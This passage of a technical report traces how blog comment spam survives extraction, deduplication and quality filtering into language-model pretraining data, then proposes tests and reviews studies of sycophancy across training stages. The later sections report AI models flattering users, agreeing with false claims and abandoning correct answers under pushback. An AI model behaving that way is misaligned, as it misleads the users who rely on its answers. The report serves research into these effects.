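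Li and colleagues didn't count comments, so any effect on comment spam is an inference. Because DCLM's quality filter scores whole pages, a long thread could push a good article below the threshold in one extractor's version, while another extractor's version without the thread passes. An interesting discussion could also lift a thin article above the threshold. Combining extractors gives each page several chances to pass, and the version that passes may be the one with the spam.

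The rule for choosing between versions also matters. Li and colleagues tested two rules, one of which took the Resiliparse version if it had survived, then Trafilatura's, then jusText's, because that order gave the most tokens. Choosing longer text would probably favor comments as well.

Extraction mistakes are also likely to affect whole sites at once, because pages on the same blog usually share a design. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that for more than a quarter of domains with at least 50 surviving pages, at least 60% of those pages came from a single extractor. A blog design with unusual container names could therefore leave thousands of comment threads in one dataset and none in another.

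These results can't isolate the effect of comments, since the three extractors differ in many other ways. A better experiment would run one extractor twice on the same pages, first with comment extraction on and then with it off, and compare which pages are kept. It would require no model training beyond the existing quality filter.

### How MinHash finds duplicate pages

Comparing every page in a crawl with every other would take far too long, so most developers use MinHash, which estimates how similar two pages are from a short list of numbers for each. Hugging Face used it for FineWeb.

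1. **Split each page into short word sequences.** With sequences of five words, "knead the dough for ten minutes" gives "knead the dough for ten" and "the dough for ten minutes". The similarity s of two pages is the number of different sequences they share, divided by the number that occur on either page. Identical pages have a similarity of 1, and pages with nothing in common have a similarity of 0.

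2. **Turn the sequences into numbers.** A hash function assigns each sequence a number that looks random but is always the same for that sequence. The program keeps only the lowest number on each page. Every sequence on the two pages is equally likely to have the lowest number, so the chance that both pages have the same lowest number is s.

3. **Repeat this with 112 hash functions.** Each page now has a list of 112 numbers, however long the page is.

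4. **Sort the numbers into 14 groups of 8.** Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group.

5. **Keep one page from each set of duplicates.**

The chance that all eight numbers in a group match is s⁸. The chance that this fails to happen in all 14 groups is (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, so the chance of declaring the pages duplicates is

P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

FineWeb's MinHash deduplication uses 112 hash functions in 14 groups of 8. If two documents have a similarity of 0.75, the chance that it flags them as duplicates is about 77%. That chance falls to 56% at a similarity of 0.7 and rises to 98.8% at 0.85. RefinedWeb used 9,000 hash functions in 450 groups of 20, which gives a sharper cutoff but takes far more computing power.

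Now suppose two blogs have posts about different subjects and the same block of spam underneath. Each page has 900 word sequences of its own, and the spam adds 100 that both share. Their similarity is

s = 100 / (900 + 900 + 100) ≈ 0.053,

and the chance of a match is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, or roughly one in a billion. MinHash will almost certainly keep both pages and both copies of the spam.

The pages really are different, so this isn't an error. To have an even chance of a match, they would need a similarity of about 0.68, or about 3,900 shared sequences of spam, which is more than four times the length of either article. MinHash can therefore remove copies of pages dominated by identical spam, but not ordinary posts with a few spam comments each. When Graf and colleagues added page-level deduplication to their test, it had no effect on how many of their inserted comments survived.

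### Repeated lines and reworded templates

Software can also find repeated lines or paragraphs and delete only those. C4's developers deduplicated by line, according to Hugging Face. If the same spam comment appears on 1,000 pages, this method can remove nearly every copy and leave the articles intact.

Trafilatura can remove repeated passages. This feature is off by default, but NVIDIA's software turns it on and also leaves comment extraction on, which is the default. The duplicate check applies only to passages of at least 100 characters and allows two repetitions. Example A is long enough to be checked, but "Great post!" is too short and could recur indefinitely.

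Exact matching misses reworded templates, and running MinHash on individual comments wouldn't help much either, at least with FineWeb's settings. A spammer could reword example A by changing "Great" to "Nice", "learned" to "gained", "friends" to "colleagues", "talented" to "skilled", "site" to "blog" and "furniture" to "seating". Each change can alter up to five of the comment's 31 five-word sequences, and only 9 remain after all six changes. The two comments then have a similarity of 9 / 53, or about 0.17, and about a one in 100,000 chance of matching. Shorter sequences and a lower threshold would catch more variants, but they would also match more genuine comments, since readers often thank bloggers in similar words.

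### Why old pages appear many times

Common Crawl releases a new snapshot of the web every month or two and fetches some of the same pages again. An unchanged post from 2012 could appear in dozens of snapshots with the same comments. FineWeb combines 96 snapshots, beginning in 2013, so its developers had to decide whether to remove copies across all snapshots or only within each one.

Hugging Face first removed duplicates across all the snapshots, starting with the most recent and working backward. It kept a page from an older snapshot only if the page matched nothing in the newer ones. The oldest snapshots lost more than 90% of their text, and the whole collection shrank from about 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion. But models trained on a sample of the result were hardly better than models trained on data that hadn't been deduplicated.

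Hugging Face trained one model on the 10% of a 2013 snapshot's text that had survived deduplication and another on text that deduplication had removed. The removed text produced the better model. Hugging Face then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and gave clearly better scores, so it used this method for FineWeb.

"The FineWeb Datasets: Decanting the Web for the Finest Text Data at Scale" attributes the benefit of deduplication mainly to removing enormous sets of copies, some with hundreds of thousands of pages. Smaller sets, with fewer than about 100 copies, may be better left alone, because pages that match nothing in any other snapshot tend to be worse. An unchanged blog post can have at most 96 copies in FineWeb, one for each snapshot, so deduplicating each snapshot separately leaves them in place.

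Removing duplicates within each snapshot leaves far more spam from old comment threads than removing them across all snapshots. Suppose an abandoned post has 50 spam comments and appears unchanged in 40 snapshots. Removing duplicates across all snapshots would leave one copy of the page, with 50 spam comments. Removing them only within each snapshot would leave 40 copies, with 2,000 spam comments in total, assuming the page passes the other filters. It would probably pass either every time or never, since the filters and the text are the same each time.

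A model may be trained on only some of the 40 copies. FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens, so a random sample of one trillion would include this page 2.7 times on average. Hugging Face simulated a more extreme case, in which every page in a 20-trillion-token collection had 100 copies. A sample of a billion tokens contained almost no repeats, but in a sample of a trillion, most pages appeared several times. A small training experiment can therefore fail to show how repetition would affect a full-size model.

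Repetition increases the share of comment spam only if pages with spam have more copies than other pages. Their age makes this plausible, because a post from 2012 could be in all 96 snapshots, while one from the collection's last year could be in about a dozen at most. But Common Crawl favors well-linked domains, which could leave out many abandoned blogs. Counting how often a sample of those blogs appears in the crawl index would show which effect is stronger.

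Even deduplication across snapshots can miss a page whose comment thread is still filling with spam. Suppose a page has 1,000 sequences of words in one snapshot, and new spam has added another 1,000 by the next. The two versions have a similarity of 0.5 and only about a 5% chance of being matched. Both would probably stay in the dataset, so the article and its earlier comments would appear twice. If the new spam had added only 100 sequences, the chance of a match would be over 99.9%.

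Deleting the spam from a website doesn't remove it from snapshots that Common Crawl has already taken. If a blogger cleans up a thread in 2022, deduplication across snapshots can discard the older versions and keep the clean one, as long as they are similar enough. Deduplication within each snapshot never compares versions from different snapshots, so the spam in the older ones remains in the training text.

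## How rules and quality classifiers treat pages with spam comments

Developers discard most crawled pages before training. They usually begin with fixed rules, such as a minimum length. Many then apply a quality classifier, a small model that scores pages by how closely they resemble text the developers consider good. Rules and classifiers mostly keep or drop whole pages, so a spam comment usually remains or is removed with the article above it.

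### How many pages the rules remove

When the Allen Institute for AI built Dolma 3, the training collection for its Olmo 3 models, it counted the pages that each rule removed. It started with 252.6 billion pages from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. The rules left 38.7 billion, or about 15%, before deduplication.

| Reason for removal | Share of the starting pages |
|---|---|
| Blocked web address | 0.9% |
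| Too short or too long | 40.4% |
| Too many symbols or too few letters | 22.1% |
| Repetition within the page | 12.5% |
| Too little text left after removing boilerplate lines | 2.8% |
| Not in English | 2.4% |
| Too many questionable sentences | 3.7% |

The share of pages attributed to each rule depends on the order of the rules. A page that is both too short and full of symbols counts only under length because the length rule ran first. Other collections lose pages on a similar scale. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that 23% of Common Crawl's documents remained after filtering.

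Developers accept these losses because models trained on the remaining text score better. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) compared a corpus filtered only by address and language with one that added the standard page-level rules. The rules cut the corpus from 42.4 to 23.4 billion tokens but raised a small model's average benchmark score from 41.8 to 44.2. None of these counts separates pages with comments from other pages.

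### Examples A and B under the usual rules

Three invented pages show how the rules affect comment spam:

- **The praise page** is an abandoned post that contains only a photo. Below it are 40 comments in the style of example A, the flattering advertisement for garden furniture, each from a different template.
- **The keyword page** has the same photo and 40 comments in the style of example B, the string of search terms about watches.
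- **The recipe page** has 900 words about baking bread, 300 words of genuine comments, and 300 words of spam in both styles.

| Rule | Praise page | Keyword page | Recipe page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked addresses | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Length | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Symbols | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Repetition | Probably passes | Probably fails | Probably passes |
| End punctuation | Depends on where the links are | Fails | Depends mostly on the recipe |
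| Stop words | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Banned phrases | Probably passes | May fail | Probably passes |

An address blocklist compares the page's own address with lists of unwanted sites or words. The pipeline of Gowtham and colleagues runs this check before analyzing any text. The recipe page could therefore pass with comments advertising a casino, even if the casino's own site were on the list.

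Length rules count the comments as part of the page. Suppose the minimum is 50 words. A 20-word post would fail by itself, but one comment like example A would bring it to 55 words. Spam can also make a page too long. If the maximum is 100,000 words, 3,000 comments like example A would put any article over the limit.

The symbol rule in *Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier Allen Institute collection, drops pages with more than one symbol for every ten words. Such rules typically count hash signs and ellipses, and neither example has any. A 17-word comment with two hashtags would exceed the limit if it were the whole page, but on the recipe page it would add only two symbols to about 1,500 words.

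Repetition rules come closer to targeting spam. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* describes many crawled pages as machine-generated spam made up mainly of keyword lists, boilerplate or special characters. Its filters remove pages that repeat too many lines, paragraphs or word sequences. The keyword page fits that description well, since "watches" alone makes up almost a quarter of example B. The praise page is more likely to pass because its sentences are more varied.

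Exact copies of a comment can also get a good article removed. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a rule that removes a page if duplicated lines contain at least 10% of its characters. Suppose a 900-word recipe has four identical copies of example A and no other comments. If the rule counts every copy after the first, the duplicates make up 105 of 1,040 words, or 10.1%, and the page fails. (This uses words as a stand-in for characters.) Under an older threshold of 20%, the page would fail with eight copies. A thread full of reworded comments would not trigger this rule, because they don't count as duplicated lines.

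*Dolma* drops any page on which a token or sequence of tokens repeats more than 100 times, but this rule affected only 0.003% of the text. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites dominated by machine-generated text, left the rule out for that reason.

### Why end punctuation gives mixed results

*Dolma* also drops a page if more than half of its lines lack a final period, question mark, exclamation point or quotation mark. Example B fails this test. Example A can fail too, despite its tidy sentences, because it ends in a web address and the extractor may put the whole comment on one line. A plain "Great post!" counts in the page's favor, even if the commenter's name links to a shop.

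Recipes can fail this rule because ingredient lists rarely have periods. A recipe with 20 lines that end in punctuation and 25 that don't would fail, because 56% of its lines are unpunctuated. Ten one-line comments ending in periods would reduce that to 45%, and the page would pass. It would pass whether the comments were thoughtful or empty praise, since the rule checks only the last character of each line.

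*DeGenTWeb* found that the rule discarded many valid pages because of menus and footers, so it used the rule to delete lines but not to reject pages. FineWeb's developers chose a much lower threshold. They compared more than 50 statistics in a high-quality and a low-quality web dataset, looking for values that separated the two, and decided to drop pages where no more than 12% of lines end in punctuation. According to *The FineWeb Datasets*, this removed about 10% of tokens, compared with 30% for the original rule from C4. The recipe would easily pass the 12% threshold with or without its comments.

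FineWeb also drops pages on which at least 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters. "Great post!" has 11 characters, so a long thread of such comments could get a short article dropped. Example A has 193 characters and would help the page pass this filter.

### Stop words and banned phrases

The version of Dolma 3's pipeline that Graf and colleagues tested requires a page to have at least two stop words. Example A meets this requirement, but example B, the keyword page, would fail. One ordinary sentence above the comments could be enough for it to pass, and any page with a real article passes.

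Lists of banned phrases are more specific. The Olmo 3 pipeline removes pages with common spam phrases and deletes lines with shop or menu text such as "items in cart". It also marks sentences as questionable if they have too many capitalized words or match patterns of junk text. A page fails if it has fewer than five sentences or at least 20% of its sentences are questionable.

Example A has no shopping cart and no row of capitalized product names, the usual signs of an online shop. Comments such as "Buy Cheap Luxury Watches Online Today" would be easier to catch, but only several together would affect a page. If a recipe has 60 acceptable sentences, 15 questionable ones would be enough to remove it, because they would make up 20% of the 75 sentences. With 14, the recipe and all the spam would pass.

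Gowtham and colleagues criticize page-level rules for discarding good text on otherwise noisy pages. The same rules also keep spam comments when the rest of the page is good.

### How a quality classifier scores a page

Rules measure surface features, so they can't tell a useful explanation from fluent nonsense. Quality classifiers try to do this by learning from examples. The one in the DCLM pipeline uses fastText, a simple method that can process a large crawl quickly. It works in three steps:

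1. It looks up a list of numbers for every word and every pair of neighboring words on the page.
2. It averages these lists.
3. It converts the average into a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the page is to belong with the good examples.

The averaging makes it possible to estimate how much spam an article can carry. Let p be a score and z = ln[p / (1 − p)] its log-odds. If spam makes up a share f of the page's words, then

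z_page ≈ (1 − f) × z_rest + f × z_spam,

where z_rest is the log-odds for everything except the spam. The formula is approximate because a few word pairs span the boundary between the two.

DCLM's cutoff is about 0.018, according to Gowtham and colleagues, which corresponds to a z of −3.99. Suppose the recipe and its genuine comments would score 0.10 without the spam, and the spam would score 0.001 by itself. Their log-odds are −2.20 and −6.91. Spam makes up 20% of the recipe page, so

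z_page ≈ 0.8 × (−2.20) + 0.2 × (−6.91) ≈ −3.14.

That is a score of about 0.04, more than twice the cutoff. The page passes with all its spam, although the spam alone would have failed by a wide margin. The page would fail once spam reached about 38% of its words. If the rest of the page scored 0.50, that limit would rise to about 58%. These scores are invented, but they show why better articles can bring more spam into the training data.

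The cutoff also varies. Graf and colleagues applied Dolma 3's thresholds, which differ by topic, so one page can be kept and another with the same score removed. Gowtham and colleagues keep a page if it passes either DCLM's classifier, with a slightly stricter cutoff, or one they trained to recognize pages similar to benchmark questions. The second classifier recovers useful pages that DCLM's rejects, and presumably the spam on them too.

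### How two classifiers change the mix of pages

Wettig and colleagues measured which page formats are selected by two popular quality classifiers, DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's. With each classifier, they took the highest-scoring pages from their 200-billion-token corpus until they had about 30 billion tokens, then compared the formats of those pages with those in the full corpus.

| Main format of the page | Share of tokens before | After DCLM's classifier | After FineWeb-Edu's classifier |
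|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 12.4% | 4.4% |
| Spam or ads | 2.2% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 26.0% | 16.2% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 5.1% | 6.7% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 2.6% | 1.2% |

These are shares of a much smaller collection, since each classifier kept only about 15% of all tokens, so a larger share doesn't mean more text. The table implies that DCLM's classifier kept about 22% of the text in comment sections and forums, discarding most of it despite favoring it, and 10% of the text on spam pages. FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept about 8% and 3%, respectively.

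The difference probably comes from the classifiers' training examples. DCLM's developers used conversations, mostly from GPT-4, and answers from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A helpful discussion thread resembles those examples. FineWeb-Edu's classifier is trained to predict a large language model's ratings of how educational a page is, and those ratings would tend to be low for casual discussion. Wettig and colleagues did not test this explanation by varying the examples.

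It fits the results for question-and-answer forums, whose share more than tripled under DCLM's classifier, and for knowledge articles (the format that includes Wikipedia), whose share more than quadrupled under FineWeb-Edu's.

The fall in "Spam / Ads" is weak evidence about spam in comments, because a recipe with spam in its comments is categorized as a tutorial. Both classifiers increased tutorials' share of the data, and DCLM's also increased that of personal blogs. If the selected blogs and tutorials had as much comment spam as the rejected ones, DCLM's classifier would have increased the share of the data made up of comment spam from those pages.

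Wettig and colleagues trained models on randomly chosen pages, mixed to match the proportions of topics and formats that each quality classifier selects. This reproduced 84% of the average benchmark gain from FineWeb-Edu's classifier but only 35% of the gain from DCLM's. The gain from DCLM's classifier therefore seems to depend more on which pages it selects within a format. Among blogs, those might be pages with cleaner comment threads or just pages with better articles, and we don't know which.

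Scoring the same pages with and without their comments, as suggested earlier for extractors, could help separate the two. If people also labeled the comments, researchers could see whether threads full of spam lower a page's score more than genuine discussions do.

### Following comments through one pipeline

Of the researchers cited here, only Graf and colleagues tracked comments from a crawl to the end of filtering. They replaced the comments on crawled pages with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words in total, and processed the pages with Dolma 3's tools. The table applies their survival rates to a million crawled pages.

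| Stage | Share that remains | Pages left per million |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The inserted comment is in the extracted text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes the general rules | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| The page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The three filtering stages together keep 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 = 5.5% of the pages that reach them. For the whole path, the result is

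0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13% of crawled pages. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) In a crawl of 2.16 billion pages, like the one from December 2025, that would be about 2.9 million pages.

Pages with their natural comments passed the filters more often, at 7.2%. If extraction keeps natural comments as often as inserted ones, the result rises to 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.072, or about 0.18%. Graf and colleagues say that replacing the comments had no significant effect. But 5.5% is about a quarter less than 7.2%, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a gap if they tested all of the roughly 6,200 pages with comments in their sample. The wording of comments may therefore affect whether a page passes, even if the article matters more.

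The final percentage is small mainly because the filters remove most pages of every kind. After the general rules and the English filters, 11.6% of the pages with inserted comments remained. Olmo 3's rules, including its English filter, kept about 15% of all pages. The two figures come from different crawls, but they don't suggest that having comments makes a page much more likely to fail the filters.

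The share of the remaining pages that have comments is more relevant to a model. If pages without comments also pass at a rate of 7.2%, pages with surviving comments would make up 0.18 / 7.2, or about 2.4%, of the filtered collection. This is lower than the original 3.4% only because extraction lost some comments. Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison probably understates how common comments are, because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages rather than of a finished collection.

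Comment spam was estimated earlier to make up 0.2% to 0.5% of crawled text. By the same reasoning, if extraction removes 28% of that spam and the filters treat pages with and without spam alike, comment spam would make up roughly 0.14% to 0.36% of the filtered text. The true share could be lower because pages overrun with spam are more likely to fail the filters, or higher if well-written blogs attract more spam than other pages that pass.

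The 5.5% is hard to apply to other collections because the English filters reject pages in other languages, which make up much of the web, whatever their comments say. If English pages pass the general rules as often as other pages do, about 13.6% of English pages with comments would pass both the rules and the quality classifier. A multilingual collection could keep more comments because it wouldn't reject pages for not being in English.

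The measurement also covers only one pipeline. FineWeb-Edu's classifier, for example, would probably keep fewer pages with long threads. The inserted text was neither flattery nor advertising, and the 7.2% for natural comments covers all kinds, from careful corrections to casino links. Measuring a survival rate for spam would require labeling the natural comments before filtering and counting how many of each kind remain.

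### Filters and machine-written comments

Much of the newest comment spam appears to come from language models, and filters might treat it differently from older spam. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran human- and machine-written YouTube comments through filters similar to those used on pretraining data. The human comments were from 2018 and 2019, before language models could have written many of them.

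The researchers had language models write new comments for the same videos. In the simplest version, one model wrote all the comments for a video. In the most elaborate, about 15 models shared the work, each writing about a theme from the human discussion, such as a technical comparison or a running joke.

Single comments are too short for most filters, so Tripto and colleagues combined them into longer documents. They then removed documents in five steps:

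1. **Copied passages.** They looked for documents that shared more than half of their 40-token passages with an earlier one. They found none.
2. **Poor readability.** They removed the least readable 1%.
3. **Unusual characters.** They removed documents whose ratio of tokens to characters was more than three standard deviations from the average.
4. **Unusual predictability.** They measured perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly, using the small model GPT-2. They removed documents more than two standard deviations from the average in either direction.
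5. **Similar meaning.** They removed documents that were nearly identical in meaning to an earlier one, even if the wording differed.

The human comments and those from the most elaborate version survived best. Tripto and colleagues attribute this to their greater variety. The filters' design supports that explanation, because steps 2 to 4 remove only outliers, while step 5 penalizes a source that keeps making the same point. None of the five steps tests whether a person wrote the text.

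Two NVIDIA classifiers scored the documents for educational value and general quality. Both human and machine-written documents scored low on educational value. On general quality, the machine-written documents clustered in the middle category, while the human ones were more spread out. Classifiers like these would therefore be poor at separating the two, and one that favors educational text would reject most of both.

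These results apply to spam only indirectly. Tripto and colleagues had already removed spam, bare web addresses, and toxic comments from the human collection, and the model-written comments weren't meant to sell anything. The documents in the study also contained only comments. If a spammer used one model to praise thousands of blogs, the comments might be very similar in meaning, and step 5 could catch them if they stood alone. But if each comment appeared under a different article, most of the text on each page would be different, and step 5 would probably keep nearly all the pages.

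## Testing a model for empty praise, topic shifts and inserted links

Some comment spam passes every filter, and a model trained on web text learns to predict it. The model may or may not write anything similar when someone asks for help with a recipe. According to the confinement hypothesis, it learns that spam follows certain cues, such as a reply form, and produces spam only after those cues. The leakage hypothesis predicts similar text in other contexts too, so the model might flatter a user or bring up an unrelated product in an ordinary conversation.

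### What next-token prediction favors

Training pushes a model to match the probability of each continuation to how often it follows the same context in the training text. Suppose spam follows 30% of reply forms and never follows a line of dialogue. The loss is lowest when the model gives spam a probability of 30% after a reply form and zero in dialogue, so a perfectly trained model would not leak spam from reply forms into dialogue.

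Real models can fall short of this. If a model gives spam a probability of 0.1% in a context where it never occurs, the loss there rises by only −ln(0.999), or about 0.001, so training may never remove the error. Training also corrects errors only in contexts that appear in the training data. A conversation with an assistant is unlike most web pages, so the model has to generalize from similar text, and a grateful comment to a blogger looks a little like a friendly reply to a user.

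The two hypotheses are harder to tell apart when cues are missing. If an extractor has discarded the reply form but kept the comments, the end of the article is the only cue that comments may follow. If 3.4% of pages have comments and 30% of those threads begin with spam, an ideal model would write spam after about 1% of articles (0.034 × 0.30). This would still be confinement, because spam appears in the same place in the training text.

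### A proposed test of a base model

No published study appears to have counted all three habits in a base model while varying the context. The design below is a proposal.

1. **Choose an open model.** OLMo 3 7B is a good candidate because its developers released the training data and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The checkpoint should predate mid-training, a late part of pretraining in which developers add selected data that can include example instructions.

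2. **Collect 200 recent blog posts.** They should be newer than the training data, so the model can't have memorized their comments.

3. **Write three prompts for each post.** The first is the article and a line break. The second adds a comment heading and the words of a reply form, such as "Name" and "Website". The third is a transcript of two people discussing the same subject, cut off just before one of them answers a question.

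4. **Draw 50 continuations from each prompt.** The software should sample from the model's own probabilities. If it always picked the likeliest token, it would almost never show something that happens 1% of the time.

5. **Label the continuations without knowing which prompt they came from.** Labelers can check whether praise is empty by swapping posts and seeing if it still fits. They should record whether each topic shift is promotional, and count addresses without "https://" as links.

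6. **Compare the three contexts.** Each habit needs its own count, along with a count of continuations that combine them. People often say "nice recipe", but they rarely follow it with the address of a furniture shop.

| Context | Prediction under confinement | Prediction under leakage |
|---|---|---|
| After an article | Spam about as often as in the training text | At least as much |
| After a reply form | The most spam | A lot of spam |
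| In plain dialogue | No more than from a model trained without comment spam | More than from such a model |

The test would produce 10,000 continuations per context. If no dialogue continuation contained spam, the true rate would probably be below 3 / 10,000, or 0.03%, assuming the samples were independent. But the 50 samples for each post share a prompt. In the worst case, the 10,000 continuations would count as only 200 independent samples, and the limit would be 1.5%.

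Comparing probabilities would be more sensitive than counting. For each context c, a researcher could measure how likely the model finds example A, the garden-furniture comment, relative to a genuine comment G of the same length:

R(c) = log p(A | c) − log p(G | c).

If R is much higher after a reply form than in dialogue, the model associates the spam with the form, even if it writes no spam in 10,000 attempts.

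This test can show that a model has a habit, but not that comment spam caused it. The model could also have learned the habit from real conversations, where people praise each other and shop assistants recommend products. The last row of the table therefore requires a second model trained without the spam. Researchers should also run the test on the finished assistant.

### Flattery and agreement

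Researchers usually treat flattery by language models as a form of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Sycophancy includes praising users and agreeing with their mistakes. Models seem more likely to learn praise than agreement from comment spam, since example A praises a blogger without agreeing with anything in the post.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether praise and agreement are separate inside a model. A model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers, h. For each behavior, they averaged these lists over replies with the behavior and replies without it, then took the difference:

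w = mean(h with the behavior) − mean(h without it).

The result, w, is a direction in the model's internal space. Exaggerated compliments to the user counted as praise, whether or not the answer was right. For example, if a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model agrees and calls the user brilliant, the reply contains both praise and false agreement.

Vennemeyer and colleagues compared the directions for false agreement, genuine agreement and praise in a model's activations using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. False agreement and genuine agreement had a similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers but only 0.07 by layer 25. Praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both in every layer. When the researchers added one of the directions to the model's activations as it generated text, the matching behavior changed a lot and the others hardly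 changed.

A model could therefore learn empty praise from comments without becoming more likely to accept false claims, and an agreement test would not detect the change. But these models were instruction-tuned, meaning they had already learned to answer requests, and base models could represent praise differently. The researchers themselves had also added the praise to the sample replies.

### Do base models agree with users?

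The evidence on base models mostly concerns agreement with users. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a short biography of a user with stated opinions, then asked a question with two possible answers. According to the summary in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), large pretrained models already agreed with the user, and reinforcement learning neither increased nor removed this agreement. Perez and colleagues suggested that the models had learned to agree from discussions between like-minded people on sites such as Reddit.

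In *OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2023) found it hard to believe that a base model, which has only the prompt to go on, would be so confident that the assistant shares the user's opinion. On questions about language research, the OpenAI base models davinci and davinci-002 (the newer of the two) agreed with the user 53.7% and 53.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Two other OpenAI models with further training, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic.

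Readers suggested the difference came from the method. One pointed out that the original prompts ended with "I believe the best answer is". Adding those words changed the results to 56.7% and 52.6%. Perez asked whether nostalgebraist had averaged probabilities instead of counting how often the agreeing answer was more likely, but both methods gave similar results. Another reader wondered whether Anthropic's "pretrained" models had already learned to imitate a polite assistant, though Perez had said they hadn't.

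Models from different developers may differ. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) tested Google's PaLM models, which have up to 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger versions agreed with users more, and instruction tuning raised agreement further.

Yao and colleagues offer a more detailed explanation. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions, with and without a suggested wrong answer. For each question, they measured how far the model's own answer was ahead of the suggested one:

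gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer).

The push is how much the suggestion reduces the gap. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Post-training made the models' leads over the second-best answer 2 to 20 times larger, so they switched less often even when the push was just as large. A test that counts only finished outputs could miss an effect of comment spam in the same way, which is another reason to measure R.

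Every base model gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from an unreliable stranger. But much of a claim's effect on the answer came from repetition. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't say which option is correct, yet it had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B. A model could learn this from almost any text, not just comment spam, since words that have just appeared are likely to appear again.

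Base models mostly kept their answers when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while the post-trained versions often gave in. Yao and colleagues conclude that Perez and colleagues had measured deference to a claim in the prompt, while much of the work blaming post-training had measured giving in during a conversation. This fits much of the evidence but doesn't explain why OpenAI's base models showed so little deference.

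### Where flattery enters training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sets of tests on three open model families at each stage of training. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Preference training then rewards the kinds of answers that people or other models prefer.

| Behavior | Base models | After supervised fine-tuning | Final models |
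|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a user's opinion | 71.4–72.1% | 79.6–91.8% | 91.7–93.5% |
| Social sycophancy | 41.2–52.9% | 74.5–83.9% | 74.0–86.8% |
| Dropping a correct answer after an argument | 59.0–78.4% | 50.9–60.5% | 42.6–67.9% |

Social sycophancy combines several measures, including reassuring users emotionally, avoiding direct advice, and accepting doubtful premises. Emotional reassurance is the closest of these to empty praise, and it rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning in all three model families. The base models already often accepted doubtful premises. None of the tests counted compliments. The base models also produced enough garbled replies that the researchers had to filter them.

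Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found an internal direction for agreement with users, then measured how strongly different texts activated it. Pretraining text had the lowest average score in every family. This is weak evidence against an effect of comment spam, because the direction came from pairs of replies that differed only in agreement, and praise may have a separate direction. The researchers also averaged the score over a whole text, so a few flattering comments would barely change the score of a long article.

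The highest-scoring fine-tuning datasets tended to contain cheerful words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun". Flattering comments might score highly too, but nobody seems to have checked. Someone could extract comments from the training text and score each one on the directions for both agreement and praise.

Even a base model's habit may not come from web pages. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages. They gave each checkpoint a moral question and an answer they had written for it, then had the user either disagree or make a neutral remark. In OLMo 3 7B, disagreement raised the chance of switching answers by 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining stage. The effect rose to 59 points within 2,000 steps of mid-training, when developers introduced data containing instructions. In the finished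 base model, the effect was still 54 points.

Someone who tested only the finished base model might blame blog comments for behavior that came from example instructions. But the behavior appears at different stages in different models. Apertus 8B changed little until supervised fine-tuning, while K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded readily from its first available checkpoint. Huang and Cai found yielding before post-training in most lineages, which seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues' results on simple objections. The results may differ because models more readily abandon an answer that a researcher wrote for them than one they produced themselves.

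Preference training can still increase flattery. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that a 52-billion-parameter assistant's feedback and answers became more biased toward users during reinforcement learning, but its tendency to repeat users' mistakes showed no clear trend.

The best-known case is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing three days later because it had made the model noticeably more flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It hadn't published an experiment isolating the effect of each change, but its account suggests that flattery can increase sharply without any change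 in the amount of web spam.

The two causes could also work together. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the base model's highest-rewarded answers. In the standard theory, training multiplies the odds of an answer by a factor that depends on its reward. Suppose this factor is 20 for a flattering answer relative to a plain one. A base model that flatters 0.1% of the time would do so about 2% of the time after training, while one that starts at 1% would reach about 17%. A slight tendency to flatter, learned from comment spam, could then matter, but only if the reward favored that kind of flattery.

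### Topic shifts and their other causes

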